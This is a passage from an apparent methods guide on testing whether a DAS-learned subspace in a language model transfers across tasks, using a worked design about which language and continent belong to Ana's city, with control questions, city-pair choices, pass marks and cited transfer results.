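The reworded question can't distinguish the three explanations, but if the subspace fails on it, the harder tests are pointless. The newspaper question can show that two tasks share something, though they may share only the output. The continent question is the first that distinguishes a shared variable from a shared output direction.

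The question about Omar is a stricter test because the model has to compare Ana's city with another city in the base story. Suppose Omar lives in Cairo in the base story, while in the source story he lives in Rome and Ana lives in Cairo. The source run's answer is "no", but the predicted answer after the swap is "yes", so a swap that only copied the finished answer would fail. Qwen's colour subspace failed this kind of test when the model had to apply a rule to the colour.

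The control questions are needed because DAS can find directions for almost any pair of answers. *CausalGym* (2024) measures this by replacing answer words such as "he" and "she" with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". In Pythia-6.9b, DAS averaged 9.95 on the real words, but its advantage on real over arbitrary words was only 2.48. A direction taken from a linear probe scored 3.42 on the real words but had an advantage of 3.79. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this control applies to a whole task, while whole-state patching provides a reference at each site.

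The author question shows whether the subspace controls language words in general. The job question shows whether it is so broad that it transfers the whole story. The English filler-gap study by Boguraev and colleagues used both kinds of control. Its verb control has the same answer words as the filler-gap tasks, and its subject-verb agreement control has different ones.

Real results can combine patterns from more than one column. If the answers to both the continent and author questions change, the subspace may contain both a shared variable and an output direction, and the researcher should try a smaller subspace or an earlier layer. The author control is also harder to interpret if the model derives the language from the author's country. The model could then use the same representation of countries for both questions, and a changed answer would reflect real sharing, but of a broader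 variable than Ana's home.

### A full design for Ana's city

The base story might read: "Ana lives with her brother. Her brother lives in Paris. Ana works as a nurse, and her favourite author is Tolstoy. Omar lives in Cairo." Each prompt gives the story, then a question, then "Answer:". The researcher trains on the language question, tests on the continent question, and swaps the subspace at the last token.

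The cities need as much care as the questions:

| City in base run | City in source run | Language | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Tokyo | French → Japanese | Europe → Asia |
| Paris | Berlin | French → German | Europe → Europe |
| Lisbon | São Paulo | Portuguese → Portuguese | Europe → South America |

Paris to Tokyo is informative for both the language and continent questions. Paris to Berlin is useful for training on language, but it does not test transfer to continents, because the model will answer "Europe" even if the swap does nothing. Same-continent pairs can therefore inflate the score. With twelve cities, six in Europe and two each in Africa, Asia and South America, 36 of the 132 ordered pairs stay within one continent, so a swap with no effect would score 27%. These pairs are still worth running as a check for disruption, but the researcher should score them separately.

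Changing Lisbon to São Paulo is a particularly good test because the language question gives DAS no reason to distinguish the two cities. If swapping in the subspace changes "Europe" to "Asia" for Tokyo but doesn't produce "South America" for São Paulo, the subspace probably holds something closer to the language than to the city. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of source prompts can leave out crucial cases, and a random draw from a list of large cities might contain few pairs like this one.

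The experiment then has these steps:

1. Check that the model answers every question well, discard the stories it gets wrong, and report how many.
2. Divide the cities and the question wordings into separate groups for training, for choosing the layer and rank, and for the final test.
3. Train the subspace on language questions, and choose its layer and rank using language questions only. If the researcher chose them by their continent scores, the test task would have helped to select the subspace.
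4. Swap the fixed subspace between continent runs, then between runs with the author, job and Omar questions.
5. Repeat the continent test with random subspaces of the same rank, with the whole state, and with a subspace trained on continents.
6. Reverse the direction by training on continents and testing on languages.
7. Train one subspace on several questions together, leaving out the continent question, and test it on that.

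A low score in the reverse test would not be surprising, because a continent subspace doesn't have to distinguish Tokyo from Seoul. But if the tasks share a representation of places, the wrong answers after a swap from Paris to Tokyo should tend to be other Asian languages, such as Korean, rather than German or Arabic.

For the last step, the training questions could be about language, currency and the river that runs through Ana's city. The river question requires DAS to separate Lisbon from Porto, which share a language and currency. As in any joint training, the subspace should have no more directions than a single question needs.

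The researcher should set the pass marks before running any cross-task swaps. They might require 80% accuracy on each question, an IIA of at least 0.9 on new language examples, and a transfer index of at least 0.7, with the continent-trained subspace as the ceiling. On the author and job questions, the score should be no more than 0.05 above the random floor. These numbers are judgement calls, so the plan should also state how to treat a result close to the mark. With a floor of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.95, an index of 0.7 corresponds to an IIA of 0.68. With 400 independent swaps, the 95% interval around that IIA is about 0.05 in each direction, so the index could be between 0.65 and 0.75. The real uncertainty is larger if swaps reuse the same few cities, because those swaps are not independent.

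### Close pairs and distant pairs

An intervention can transfer between similar tasks for trivial reasons, such as common answer words, and can fail between dissimilar tasks for many reasons unrelated to the variable. Shih and colleagues' results on authority show how much the conclusion can depend on how similar the tasks are. Within questions about colours, a direction learned from one kind of cue, such as the wording of the claim, also worked for most other kinds, such as the credibility of its source. From these results alone, a researcher might have concluded that Qwen has one general direction for authority.

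Shih and colleagues then kept the prompt structure but asked what objects are made of, so none of the answers were colours. They swapped the values along the learned directions between high-authority and low-authority prompts and measured how much of the normal difference in the model's choices the swap reproduced.

| Directions learned on | Tested on colours | Tested on materials |
|---|---|---|
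| Colours | 73.6% | 8.5% |
| Materials | 21.4% | 57.4% |

The colour directions did only slightly better on materials than the strongest control directions, which reached 4.3%. However, when the researchers kept the material directions and inserted values from colour prompts along them, they reproduced 68% of the difference. Using the colour task's average values for high and low authority reproduced 70%. The value in this experiment is little more than "high" or "low", so its transfer is weaker evidence than the transfer of a city, which has many possible values.

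Transfer can also decline gradually within one task. Rai and colleagues asked Qwen about objects at different positions in a list and compared the circuits for those positions. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the share of their combined connections that appeared in both. The overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions but only 0.41 for the first and eighth, and transfer also weakened as the positions got farther apart.

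It therefore helps to change one thing at a time. In Juan and colleagues' study, recovery was 77% when only the operation changed and 53% when only the format changed. The averages imply that it was about 38% when both changed, close to the product of the two separate figures, 41%. Testing only the double change would have shown weak transfer but would not have revealed that the format caused most of the loss.

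The more two tasks differ, the more informative a success is and the less informative a failure is. For Ana, a sensible first test is therefore the continent question, worded almost the same as the language question. If the subspace transfers, the researcher can change the wording next and then try the comparison with Omar. If it doesn't, the newspaper question is a better next test than a less similar one.
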